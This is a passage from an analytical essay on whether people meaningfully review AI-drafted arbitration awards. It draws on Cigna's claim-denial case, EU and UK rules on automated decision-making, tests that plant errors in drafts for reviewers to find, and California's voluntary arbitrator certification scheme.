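The last cause is that a wrong draft can be just as well written as a right one. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) tested AI models on predicting the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, and three people scored the models' reasoning. Across 60 scored answers, the comprehensiveness of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the predicted outcome was correct (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match). Thorough reasoning is therefore a poor basis for an arbitrator to approve a draft.

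Asking the tool to explain its recommendations may not help reviewers catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Polished language could plausibly make people more credulous too, but this is less certain because the studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion* did not test it directly.

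### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-documented case of apparent rubber-stamping comes from health insurance. The American insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX, which checked each test or procedure against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. It marked mismatched claims for denial and sent them to a company doctor. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PXDX was a simple matching program, not generative AI, but the doctors' role was much like that of an arbitrator who signs a finished draft.

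Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company's doctors approved denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and the denial letters carried a doctor's signature.

One denial letter went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though only the test could have shown one. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

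Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and later, according to Becker's, "riddled with factual errors". It said that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers, which came from Cigna's internal documents.

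Cigna also gave its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases each had handled. Debbie Day, a former Cigna medical director, alleged in a later ProPublica story that review speed helped determine raises and bonuses. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, Cigna replied that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors' work.

Day also described a process closer to AI drafting, in which nurses prepared the wording of a denial and doctors under pressure to keep up could paste it in and move on. She said people at Cigna called this "click and close". According to the account reprinted by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, Cigna said it does not allow its doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and expects them to review cases thoroughly and independently.

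A California lawsuit accused Cigna of wrongfully delegating doctors' duty to its PXDX software. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), customers who appealed a denial won about 80% of the time. This isn't the system's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial.

The comparison with arbitration has limits. Cigna saves money when it denies a claim, whereas an arbitrator should have no stake in who wins, and a $40,000 dispute will usually get more attention than a $350 blood test. But van Terheyden could appeal twice, the second time to a doctor outside the company, while the owner in the building dispute would have no right to have another arbitrator read the emails.

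## What counts as meaningful human involvement?

A patient who received a Cigna denial letter could see a doctor's signature but could not tell whether the doctor had opened the file. Arbitration law has the same problem, because it requires arbitrators to decide cases personally but seldom describes what that involves. Data protection law has had to be more specific, because companies that automate decisions about people often say that an employee made the final decision.

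France's 1978 data protection law barred courts from basing decisions that assess human behaviour solely on automated processing, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The European Union extended the idea to other decisions in 1995, and it now appears in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

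An award that orders a homeowner to pay $40,000 has a legal effect, but Article 22 protects only individuals, so a property company could not use it. A homeowner who agreed to an AI ruling might also fall under the consent or contract exception, and would then have only the right to ask for a person to step in afterwards. The article's drafters may not have had awards in mind, since the GDPR's preamble describes evaluations of "personal aspects" such as reliability or economic situation. Article 22 is mainly useful for arbitration because regulators and courts have spent years working out when a person's part in a decision counts as meaningful.

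The obvious loophole is to add one employee who approves everything. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines from 2017. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the human's part must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### A credit score that was already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) by examining the automated step that came before the human decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, claimed trade secrecy for the rest, and added that its customers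 made the actual decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating SCHUFA's credit score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached the number. They also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

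The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator makes a "preliminary decision", as the AAA's rules term it. If human arbitrators signed nearly every draft unchanged, a lawyer could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the draft was the real decision. But the CJEU took the banks' heavy reliance on the credit score as given, so it did not have to distinguish reliance from informed agreement. An arbitrator who checks 50 good drafts and signs them all has agreed with each one without relying on it. The arbitrator can also open every exhibit behind a draft, whereas the bank could not see how the score was calculated.

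### Two Uber employees and one interview

A Dutch trial court had to decide whether people had really taken part in Uber's decision to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes how software flagged suspicious activity using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision under internal protocols that required them to look at other facts as well. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", noting that the two employees had to agree.

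In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond.

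The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough.

As far as the summaries show, the same software and the same kind of team handled all four accounts. For the fourth, Uber could point to something a person had done that the software could not, and that could have changed the result. For the other three, Uber's description of its procedure was not enough, even though the procedure looked sound on paper. An arbitral institution that answers a complaint by describing its workflow would be making the same argument.

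Another difference from arbitration is that Uber had to show what its employees did, whereas a party challenging an award has to prove what the arbitrator failed to do.

Regulators can also impose penalties that arbitration law lacks. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* announced a fine for a related practice, Uber's automatic suspension of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had poor customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

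### The United Kingdom's definition

The United Kingdom now sets out the human's role in automated decisions by statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that this moved the law from a general ban with narrow exceptions towards permission with safeguards. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide those safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

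Under the new law a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, set out how it reads those words in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
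- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects meaningful human involvement in every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system or entering its data does not count either. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

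The guidance gives the example of an employee whom an automated clocking-in system flags as repeatedly late. A human resources manager reviews the attendance data and then decides to issue a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful involvement. This is rather generous, because the manager has only the system's own data and the ICO does not require anyone to ask the employee why they were late. The Amsterdam court, which gave weight to the interview, might have required more.

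The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that final guidance would follow in the summer, but the ICO does not appear to have published it by early December. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due to take effect until 2027.

Inside Privacy reports that many employers described their automated recruitment tools as support for human decisions, but that the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. A draft ICO impact assessment (2026) also reports that organisations apply the standard inconsistently. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the Dutch regulator has published guidelines on meaningful intervention.

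### Five elements of a common test

These sources overlap enough to yield a single test, which the table applies to the building dispute.

| Element | Basis in data protection law | How the arbitrator could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The EU guidelines and the ICO both require the power to change the decision | The arbitrator can comment on the draft but cannot reverse it |
| Information | The ICO wants the reviewer to consider the underlying data; in the Uber case the interview supplied information from outside the software | The arbitrator reads the AI chronology and never opens the emails |
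| Competence | The EU guidelines require competence, and the ICO requires training in the system's limits | The arbitrator knows construction law but assumes that the chronology is complete |
| Time | No express requirement in the ICO's list | The arbitrator spends 20 minutes on 340 pages |
| A real chance of a different outcome | The ICO requires involvement that can affect the result before the decision applies | The arbitrator would have signed the draft whatever the exhibits showed |

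The ICO's list omits time, but the other elements depend on it. A reviewer with full authority and excellent training cannot consider 340 pages in 20 minutes, which allows about three and a half seconds a page. David L. Evans's test of independent judgment includes time.

The last element is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what the arbitrator would have done if the evidence had been different. Arbitrators don't have to change a certain share of drafts to meet it. If the builder is owed $40,000 and the draft awards $40,000, a meaningful review ends in agreement.

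### What arbitral bodies ask of arbitrators

Most guidance from arbitration's professional bodies concerns the arbitrator's duty not to delegate. The AAA is among the bodies that ask arbitrators to review the evidence directly and verify AI output.

In a 2025 guideline, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a London-based professional body, advises arbitrators not to give up their decision-making powers to AI and to verify what it produces. They should also avoid using it for tasks such as legal analysis if this could influence a procedural or substantive decision, and they remain responsible for every aspect of the award. Ciarb encourages arbitrators to consult the parties about using AI and supplies template agreements and procedural orders. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines also bar arbitrators from delegating their personal mandate and from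 letting AI replace their independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence.

California's lawmakers seem to have drawn on both documents, because the wording of SB 574 closely matches theirs. The deleted language on independent analysis closely resembles the Silicon Valley text, and the deleted language on influential tasks closely resembles the Ciarb text. An arbitrator in Los Angeles may therefore still encounter these duties as professional guidance, though it is normally binding only if the parties or the institution adopt it.

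Of the five elements, the arbitral guidance is strong on authority and information, and it goes further than the ICO by making one named person answerable for the whole award. It is weaker on proof, where the ICO at least expects a record. The Ciarb and Silicon Valley texts do not set a minimum review time or require the arbitrator to read the evidence before the AI's analysis, and the AAA's standards do not make clear how a breach would be proved.

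### Reviewing one claim, step by step

The five elements can be turned into a working procedure for the $40,000 invoice, a claim that the arbitrator decides on documents alone.

1. **Read the record first.** The arbitrator reads both sides' submissions and then the exhibits, and only afterwards opens the AI's analysis. Arbitrators on the AAA's platform would have to choose this order themselves.
2. **Write down a provisional view.** Half a page is enough: who should win each issue, roughly how much, which exhibits decide it, and what would change the arbitrator's mind.
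3. **Read the draft and list every difference from the note.** If the note mentions an early email complaining about delay and the draft does not, the omission shows up at once. A reviewer who started with the draft would have had nothing to compare it with.
4. **Check every citation.** The arbitrator confirms that each authority exists, that it supports the point and that it is still good law, and then looks for authority on the other side.
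5. **Trace every decisive fact to an exhibit.** A fact is decisive if the result would change were it false. The arbitrator also searches the file for evidence against it, which gives a second chance to find the owner's email if the first reading missed it.
6. **Give reasons for agreement as well as for change.** "I agree with the draft" is not a reason. "The email of 3 March asks when the painters will finish and does not complain of delay" is one, because it depends on the exhibit.
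7. **Keep a log.** It records the order of the steps, the time each took, the documents opened, the citations checked and the changes made.

Besides taking time, the second step can anchor the arbitrator to a provisional view, which they may then defend against a better draft, much as the physicians with a chatbot failed to benefit from answers better than their own. The sixth step should therefore also cover the parts of the draft that the arbitrator rejects. This step can still fail, since an arbitrator in a hurry can ask a chatbot to write the reasons for agreeing with the draft.

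No one appears to have timed this procedure. The estimates below assume two minutes for each page of submissions, 30 seconds for each page of exhibits, ten minutes for each citation and five minutes for each decisive fact. The small file has 20 pages of submissions and 60 of exhibits, and its draft has three citations and four decisive facts. The larger file has 40 pages of submissions and 300 of exhibits, and its draft has six citations and eight decisive facts.

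| Step | Small file | Larger file |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record | 70 minutes | 230 minutes |
| Write the provisional view | 15 | 20 |
| Read the draft and list differences | 20 | 30 |
| Check the citations | 30 | 60 |
| Trace the decisive facts | 20 | 40 |
| Give reasons | 20 | 30 |
| Complete the log | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | **3 hours** | **7 hours** |
| Cost at $500 an hour | $1,500 | $3,500 |

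The small file fits within the AAA's $2,500 fee. The larger one exceeds it by $1,000 before any of the AAA's own costs, so the options are a lower rate, a higher fee or a skipped step. Reading the record takes more than half the time on the larger file, so it is the most tempting step to skip, though it is probably the most important one to keep.

AI would still save some time. If researching and writing a short award from scratch took five hours, an arbitrator without AI would need almost nine hours for the larger file, including the reading. Seven hours with AI is about a fifth less. A much larger saving on a file of this size would suggest that the arbitrator had not read all of it.

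### Why change rates say so little

An institution trying to detect rubber-stamping would probably start by counting how often its arbitrators change the outcome of an AI draft. This is easy to count, but on its own the count is nearly useless for judging any one arbitrator.

Suppose 5% of drafts reach the wrong result, and a perfect reviewer changes exactly those. This reviewer has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of changing none of 20 drafts, which is the same record as someone who never opened a file. The chance of a record with no changes falls below 5% only after 59 drafts. For a reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong drafts and never changes a correct one, it takes 99. Few arbitrators are likely to handle that many AI-drafted awards soon.

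A high rate of changes to AI drafts is no better evidence of meaningful review than a low one, because an arbitrator can rewrite every paragraph for style and still leave the wrong party paying. Counting changes to the outcome or amount separately from edits to the wording helps, but even a changed outcome may be a mistake.

Time records are better at showing that a review was inadequate than at showing that it was careful. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim rules out any reading of the patient's file. A log showing that an arbitrator opened four of 60 exhibits, or signed 12 minutes after the draft appeared, would be nearly as strong evidence of inadequate review. Long times show much less, because a file can stay open on a screen while nobody reads it, and some arbitrators will leave files open once they know that the institution monitors their time.

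A second arbitrator could also decide a sample of closed cases from the record, without seeing the AI draft. If arbitrators who see the drafts agree with them far more often than the second arbitrators do, the drafts are influencing decisions. The comparison would not show whether that influence improves the decisions, and it would roughly double the human work on each sampled case.

### Planting 20 errors

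The most direct test of human review is to put known errors into draft awards and count how many the reviewer finds. Airport security does something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage.

Suppose an institution gives one arbitrator 20 drafts, each based on a closed or invented case and each containing one serious error. The arbitrator finds 12 of the errors, or 60%. With so few drafts, that figure depends heavily on luck. Its standard error, the typical distance between a result like this and the true rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Two standard errors either way gives a range of about 38% to 82%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives a 95% range of 39% to 78%.

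An arbitrator who catches the serious errors in 12 of 20 test drafts might miss more than half of such errors overall, or fewer than a quarter. The test also cannot rank arbitrators reliably. If two arbitrators each catch 70% of errors on average, their scores on 20 drafts will differ by four or more over a fifth of the time, so a colleague who caught 16 may be no better than the one who caught 12. Narrowing the range to ten percentage points either side of the score would take about 92 drafts.

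The kinds of error matter as much as the total. The table shows one way the 12 could have come about.

| Planted error | Planted | Found | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or misquoted citation | 7 | 7 | 65–100% |
| Misstated fact or sum | 6 | 4 | 30–90% |
| Material evidence left out | 7 | 1 | 3–51% |
| All errors | 20 | 12 | 39–78% |

Even with numbers this small, the ranges for citations and omissions do not overlap. This arbitrator checks the footnotes but probably does not read the exhibits, which the single figure of 60% would not have shown.

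Rubber-stamping is much easier to detect than mediocre reviewing. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss all five errors in a five-draft test only about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power), while someone who signs everything would miss them every time. At three hours a draft and $500 an hour, a five-draft test costs $7,500 per arbitrator, compared with $30,000 for 20 drafts. If the 17 arbitrators named on the AAA's product page each took the short test, the 85 results would also give a detection rate for the group. If that rate were 60%, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, and somewhat more if the arbitrators differ a lot in skill. Testing all 17 would cost about $127,500, a considerable sum for a service that charges $2,500 a case.

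If each draft contains several deliberate errors, a reviewer who finds one will look harder for the others and get a misleadingly high score, though testing this way would take less work.

A good test also needs sound drafts, because reviewers can add errors as well as remove them. If 5% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of those reduces total errors only if the reviewer also spoils fewer than about 3% of the sound ones. An arbitrator who correctly leaves 20 sound drafts alone could still spoil up to about 14% of sound drafts in general. Ruling out a 3% rate takes around 100 sound drafts with no bad change, so an institution could realistically measure this only across its whole panel.

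Arbitrators who know they are being tested will also read more carefully than they do in ordinary fixed-fee work. The test is hard to disguise as a real appointment, which involves conflict checks with named parties. Planting errors in live cases would measure everyday behaviour, but the software would have to reveal each error and stop the arbitrator from signing until they had removed it and reconsidered the result. The parties would need to agree in advance, and some would reasonably refuse. Closed cases with the names changed are safer, provided that the institution treats the score as the arbitrator's best performance and not the usual one.

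### Logs and the secrecy of deliberations

Arbitrators can fairly object that a log exposes their thinking. Secrecy lets them change their minds without having to defend an early doubt in court. If a losing party could read the provisional note, it could use any difference between the note and the award to argue for setting the award aside, and arbitrators would soon write notes with no useful content.

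However, much of a log records facts about the process, not the deliberation. These include the hours an arbitrator spent, the exhibits opened, the citations checked and when the AI draft first appeared on the screen. Parties already see similar information when arbitrators bill by the hour. An institution could give both sides a one-page summary of these facts with every award, so that nobody had to make an accusation to get it.

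The provisional note, the prompts and the successive drafts reveal reasoning, so the platform could time-stamp and seal them when the arbitrator opens the AI's analysis or signs the award. This would also prevent an arbitrator from writing the "first" view afterwards. Arb-med already uses a sealed award in a similar way.

Data protection law offers a model for when a court could see the sealed material. Companies often cite trade secrecy when they refuse to explain automated decisions. Uber did so, and the Amsterdam court found its complete refusal disproportionate. Rijo reports that in a separate case in February 2025, the CJEU held that a company must submit such a claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply use it to refuse an answer. By the same logic, a judge could read the sealed material privately when a challenger shows something specific, such as an invented legal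 authority or a summary showing that the decisive exhibit was never opened. The judge would look only for evidence that the arbitrator had decided the case, and would not reconsider who should have won.

Such a rule would still produce extra litigation, since losing parties have a strong reason to ask for the records. A demanding threshold would stop most of these requests, but it would also miss some arbitrators who relied on the draft and left no visible sign. Because the winner has a year to seek confirmation under the Federal Arbitration Act, an institution should keep the records available to courts for at least that long, and longer if a case is pending.

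A platform's log records only what happens on the platform. If an arbitrator pastes the file into a private chatbot and then clicks through every exhibit on the platform, the log will show nothing wrong. Planted errors would reveal this only if the chatbot missed them too.

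## Should the human reviewer have to be certified?

An institution can test its own arbitrators with planted errors and check their logs. A rule that only a "certified" person may issue the ruling would instead require a credential that an outside body grants before the person takes any case. Many legal systems require no credential for arbitrators. Neither the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) nor the UNCITRAL Model Law sets professional qualifications, so the builder and the owner could agree to appoint a law professor or a retired site manager.

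A certificate normally shows the public that its holder has met some standard, without barring others from the work. Requiring one before anyone may sign an AI-drafted award would in effect make it a licence, because people without it could not sign.

### Lists and qualifications

Some systems limit who may decide. Arizona's courts appoint arbitrators for certain civil lawsuits from a list of qualified people, and a party can object to an appointee for good cause. The pay is at most $150 a day, according to a bill summary from the Arizona Legislature. At the $500 an hour assumed for the building dispute, $150 would cover 18 minutes of work. The bill would let divorcing couples use AI-assisted arbitration, on conditions that include the couple's written agreement to use AI and on whether the result is binding.

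EU law sets qualifications for people who handle consumer disputes in listed bodies, including anyone who reviews an automated outcome there. The 2025 directive adds a general understanding of private international law for cross-border cases, and national authorities monitor the training that the bodies provide. The standard does not cover AI, so a reviewer could be fully qualified without knowing that AI tools leave things out. The AI Act's separate duty to choose competent overseers may fill part of that gap when it takes effect.

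Contracts can create lists too. The agreement in the *ARIHQ* case required the parties to choose from ten named arbitrators, but being on the list did not make the chosen arbitrator look up the authorities in the award he signed, five of which were invented.

### California's voluntary certificate

California is building the most detailed scheme of the kind that a "certified arbitrator or mediator" rule would need. Section 6173 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the State Bar, which regulates lawyers, to create a voluntary programme that certifies arbitrators, mediators and the organisations that provide them. Applicants don't have to be lawyers. The programme came from SB 940 in 2024, which Mediation Magazine's *Mediation Aspects of SB940 in California* describes as a response to a scandal over the misuse of lawyers' trust accounts, so AI was not the reason for it.

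Certified arbitrators must follow the Judicial Council's ethics standards, which already bind neutral arbitrators in most contractual arbitrations in the state. Mediators must follow standards equivalent to those for court mediation programmes. The State Bar sets the other requirements, and a 21-member working group published its draft in February in the State Bar of California's *Preliminary Report and Recommendations* (2026). The subgroup on arbitrators at first wanted no training or experience requirement, but the draft settled on three routes to certification.

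| Applicant | Training | Qualifying arbitrations |
|---|---|---|
| No law licence, law degree or conflict resolution credential | 24 hours of basic training | 3 |
| Has one of those | 8 hours of basic and 8 of further training | 3 |
| Experienced arbitrator without basic training | 8 hours of further training | 12 |

State Bar staff wanted the first two routes to require six arbitrations. They pointed out that three could mean as little as six hours of live testimony and three reasoned awards, and that the public will take the certificate as a sign of appropriate experience.

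The draft barely mentions AI. "Use of Technology" is the last of 14 topics in the 24-hour course, and the eight-hour list leaves it out, so a lawyer could qualify without any training on the subject. An organisation that wants certification must publish its policy on AI, if it has one.

The definition of a qualifying arbitration also fits AI drafting badly. It requires a contested hearing with at least two hours of live testimony. The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI Arbitrator handles only cases decided on documents, so none of those cases would count. To renew the certificate, an arbitrator needs three qualifying arbitrations in the previous two years. Someone who had spent those years only reviewing AI drafts would lose the certificate, however skilled they were at it.

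### Higher tiers and what they measure

The statute requires different levels of certification. Until the end of 2025, it tied them to specified standards of conduct. SB 253, which the governor signed in October 2025 according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), now lets the State Bar choose other criteria, including education and training. The State Bar could therefore reward training in AI review, though the February draft does not.

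The draft has three tiers. Everyone starts at the lowest and can apply to move up after a year. To reach the top tier, an arbitrator needs six hours of training a year instead of four, three hours of ethics instead of one, and active membership of a professional body. The arbitrator must also turn down new work from the parties and lawyers in a pending case, unless everyone agreed to it beforehand. That last condition protects an employee whose employer arbitrates often. But no tier requires any check on whether the arbitrator's awards are right.

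The omission is deliberate. Under section 6173 the tiers must "not reflect an assessment of the quality" of the person or firm. A consumer who sees "Tier 3" beside a name will probably assume that the tier does reflect quality.

The same clause would hinder testing reviewers on planted errors, since a score would clearly be an assessment of quality. A pass-or-fail entry test might be allowed, because the clause concerns levels. However, the draft calls the entry level Tier 1, so a challenger could argue that the clause covers that test too.

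### Complaints and revocation

From January 2027, SB 574 requires the State Bar, or a professional organisation it approves, to receive and investigate complaints. That organisation cannot be a voluntary association of lawyers. After a decision, the State Bar may publish the name of whoever broke the standards and the action it took. The earlier text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, required certified firms and practitioners to have their own complaint procedures.

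The draft rules allow a reprimand, compulsory training or loss of the certificate. These penalties might give SB 574's ban on delegation a consequence it otherwise lacks. Under the draft, certified arbitrators agree to comply with "all statutory" ethical requirements, and a complaints committee could decide that the ban is one of them. But an arbitrator who lost the certificate could keep working without it.

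The owner in the building dispute would struggle to get that far. The first review closes any complaint that clearly expresses only dissatisfaction with the outcome, and "the arbitrator missed my email" will often look like that. Staff proposed letting investigations begin without a written complaint, but the working group rejected this in the summer of 2026, according to a later article in Mediation Magazine. Even a successful complaint would leave the $40,000 award in place, because under the draft a finding is not meant to be a basis for setting aside an award.

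A badly placed sentence in SB 574 makes it unclear whether investigators could see an arbitrator's prompts and drafts. The law requires certified practitioners to hand over records relevant to a complaint, but this duty "shall only apply to a mediation where one of the parties is self-represented", according to the enacted text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy. Read literally, the duty never applies to arbitration. Daily Journal's *Mediators win narrower disclosure rules, indigent defense bill advances* (2026) reported that mediators had lobbied for weeks over confidentiality, so the sentence may only have been meant to exclude other mediations. On that reading, an investigator could ask for an arbitrator's chat log. Until the provision is tested, it is safer to assume the literal reading.

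### Not open yet

The programme does not appear to have opened by early December, so it seems no one holds the certificate yet. The informal comment period closed on 28 April 2026, and the State Bar's board must hold a formal one before it adopts anything, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposals to Implement an Alternative Dispute Resolution Certification Program* (2026). Over the summer, the working group approved the general rules and complaints procedure with changes, but left the tiers and the standards for provider organisations for August and probably September. The State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written before the February draft, gave no opening date or fee. The programme has to pay for itself, so the fee will depend partly on how many people want a voluntary certificate.

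### A certified mediator still cannot rule

Under the State Bar's draft, arbitrators and mediators apply separately, and a mediator usually needs 40 hours of mediation training and six recent mediations. That training covers communication, the stages of mediation and confidentiality, but not weighing evidence or writing an award.

The mediators' ethics standards go further. They require a certified mediator to tell the parties that any resolution needs their voluntary agreement, and they forbid coercing anyone into a decision. A certified mediator who signed an AI draft ordering the owner to pay would break these standards.

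More basically, a certificate doesn't give anyone power over a dispute. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement to arbitrate and the appointment made under it, so a certified arbitrator in California can't bind the builder and the owner without being appointed. Section 6173 may encourage people to confuse mediators with arbitrators, since it defines mediation and arbitration together as procedures with a neutral "in the decisionmaking process".

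### Training from the company that built the tool

The closest thing to a credential for reviewing AI drafts is the American Arbitration Association (AAA) training. The AAA describes it as training in reviewing AI-generated analyses, while the law firm Dechert describes the arbitrator as "specially trained in the tool". These descriptions could refer to quite different courses. Knowing how to make the software regenerate an analysis is useful, but it doesn't help an arbitrator notice that the analysis ignores an exhibit. The AAA does not appear to have published a syllabus or said whether an arbitrator can fail the training.

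The AAA knows its tool's faults better than any outside examiner could. But if it certified reviewers, it would be assessing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in reviewers who are comfortable with the tool. No widely recognised independent credential for this work seems to exist.

### What would the certificate have to test?

Subject knowledge is the obvious thing to certify, and it does help. But even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and an arbitrator can't tell from knowing construction law that a draft leaves out an email.

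Teaching arbitrators how AI goes wrong sounds better suited to the problem, but 20 hours of such teaching was not enough for the Pakistani physicians. Their course was nearly as long as California's entire basic course for arbitrators, and bad recommendations still made them less accurate. The trial didn't measure how much worse untrained doctors would have done, because everyone in it had taken the course. Such knowledge also goes out of date. The AAA fixed several faults in July 2026 and listed others that it hadn't fixed, and a certificate that lasts three years, as California's would, can't keep up with such changes.

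Of these, only measuring whether people catch errors tests the job itself, but the pass mark is hard to set. Suppose the exam has five drafts with one planted error each. If finding one error is enough, a reviewer who normally catches only 20% of errors passes about two times in three. If reviewers must find at least three, that reviewer passes only 6% of the time, but a decent one who catches 60% fails almost a third of the time.

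A certification exam cannot measure how diligently a reviewer will work years later. In an online discussion hosted by ACR-GNY (2025), a New York association of dispute resolution professionals, Steven Skulnik wrote of the AAA's tool that "the diligence of the human is crucial". An arbitrator can read every exhibit to pass the exam and then skim the next real file because the fee is fixed. Retesting and logs address that problem better than a one-time certificate does.

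### The price, the pool and the parties' choice

On the same assumptions as before, a five-draft test costs about $7,500 per arbitrator in paid time. If the certificate lasts three years, that comes to $250 a case for someone who reviews ten AI drafts a year, or a tenth of the AAA's $2,500 fee. For someone who reviews two a year, it comes to $1,250 a case, or half the fee, so occasional reviewers would drop out.

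That would leave a small group of specialists. They would be well practised, but each would decide many more cases, so one person's blind spot would affect more of them, and companies that arbitrate often would keep meeting the same few people. The AAA's product page lists only 17 arbitrators for its tool, and the AAA expects the tool to increase the number of cases.

Requiring certification would also limit the parties' freedom to choose their arbitrator, which arbitration is supposed to offer. Two construction companies with a dispute about concrete may prefer an engineer who has never taken an ethics course. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to follow the parties' method of appointment, so it could override a state's certification requirement. The companies can also protect themselves by asking candidates about AI or writing a test into their contract.

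A new employee who has to accept the employer's standard arbitration clause can't do any of that. If AI drafting spreads to employment and consumer cases, as the AAA expects, the argument for requiring reviewers to prove their competence is much stronger there than in disputes between companies.

Even in those cases, a general certificate like California's would be the wrong proof of competence, because it would mostly show that a person had taken courses and heard witnesses. A more useful rule would require the provider to test each person on the tool it uses before assigning them to review AI drafts in such cases. An outside body would set the test drafts, and the provider would publish the results for its panel as a whole. The provider would bear the cost, but it could recover some of it by using the results to find out where its tool fails.

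## Should the law require a human to issue the final ruling?

Whether to certify reviewers depends on whether the law should require them. A legislature could make awards unenforceable unless a person issued them. It could also regulate what that person does before signing, but that rule would be harder to write and much harder to enforce. Most arguments for requiring a human support the stricter rule better, because they depend on the human actually deciding the case.

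### Who answers for a wrong award

David L. Evans argues in The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2026) that human arbitrators are accountable because they put their names to their awards and can face consequences for misconduct. Software can do neither, he writes, its developers disclaim responsibility for particular outcomes, and the parties may not understand how it works. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of the law firm Reed Smith, who contributed to Er and colleagues, also value having "a real person whom parties can hold to account".

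Arbitrators face little accountability for their decisions. American courts generally protect them from lawsuits over their rulings, the AAA's rules stop parties from calling them as witnesses, and a wrong award normally stands. An arbitrator who makes a bad mistake mainly risks losing future appointments.

A human can also be blamed for somebody else's failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the system by absorbing the blame. One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because a misleading reading made them think too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored a filter problem for weeks.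 Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline blamed human error.

An arbitrator who reviews AI drafts could be in a similar position. Suppose one dismissed a claim after relying on the AAA page that could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. The award would carry the arbitrator's name, not the software developer's.

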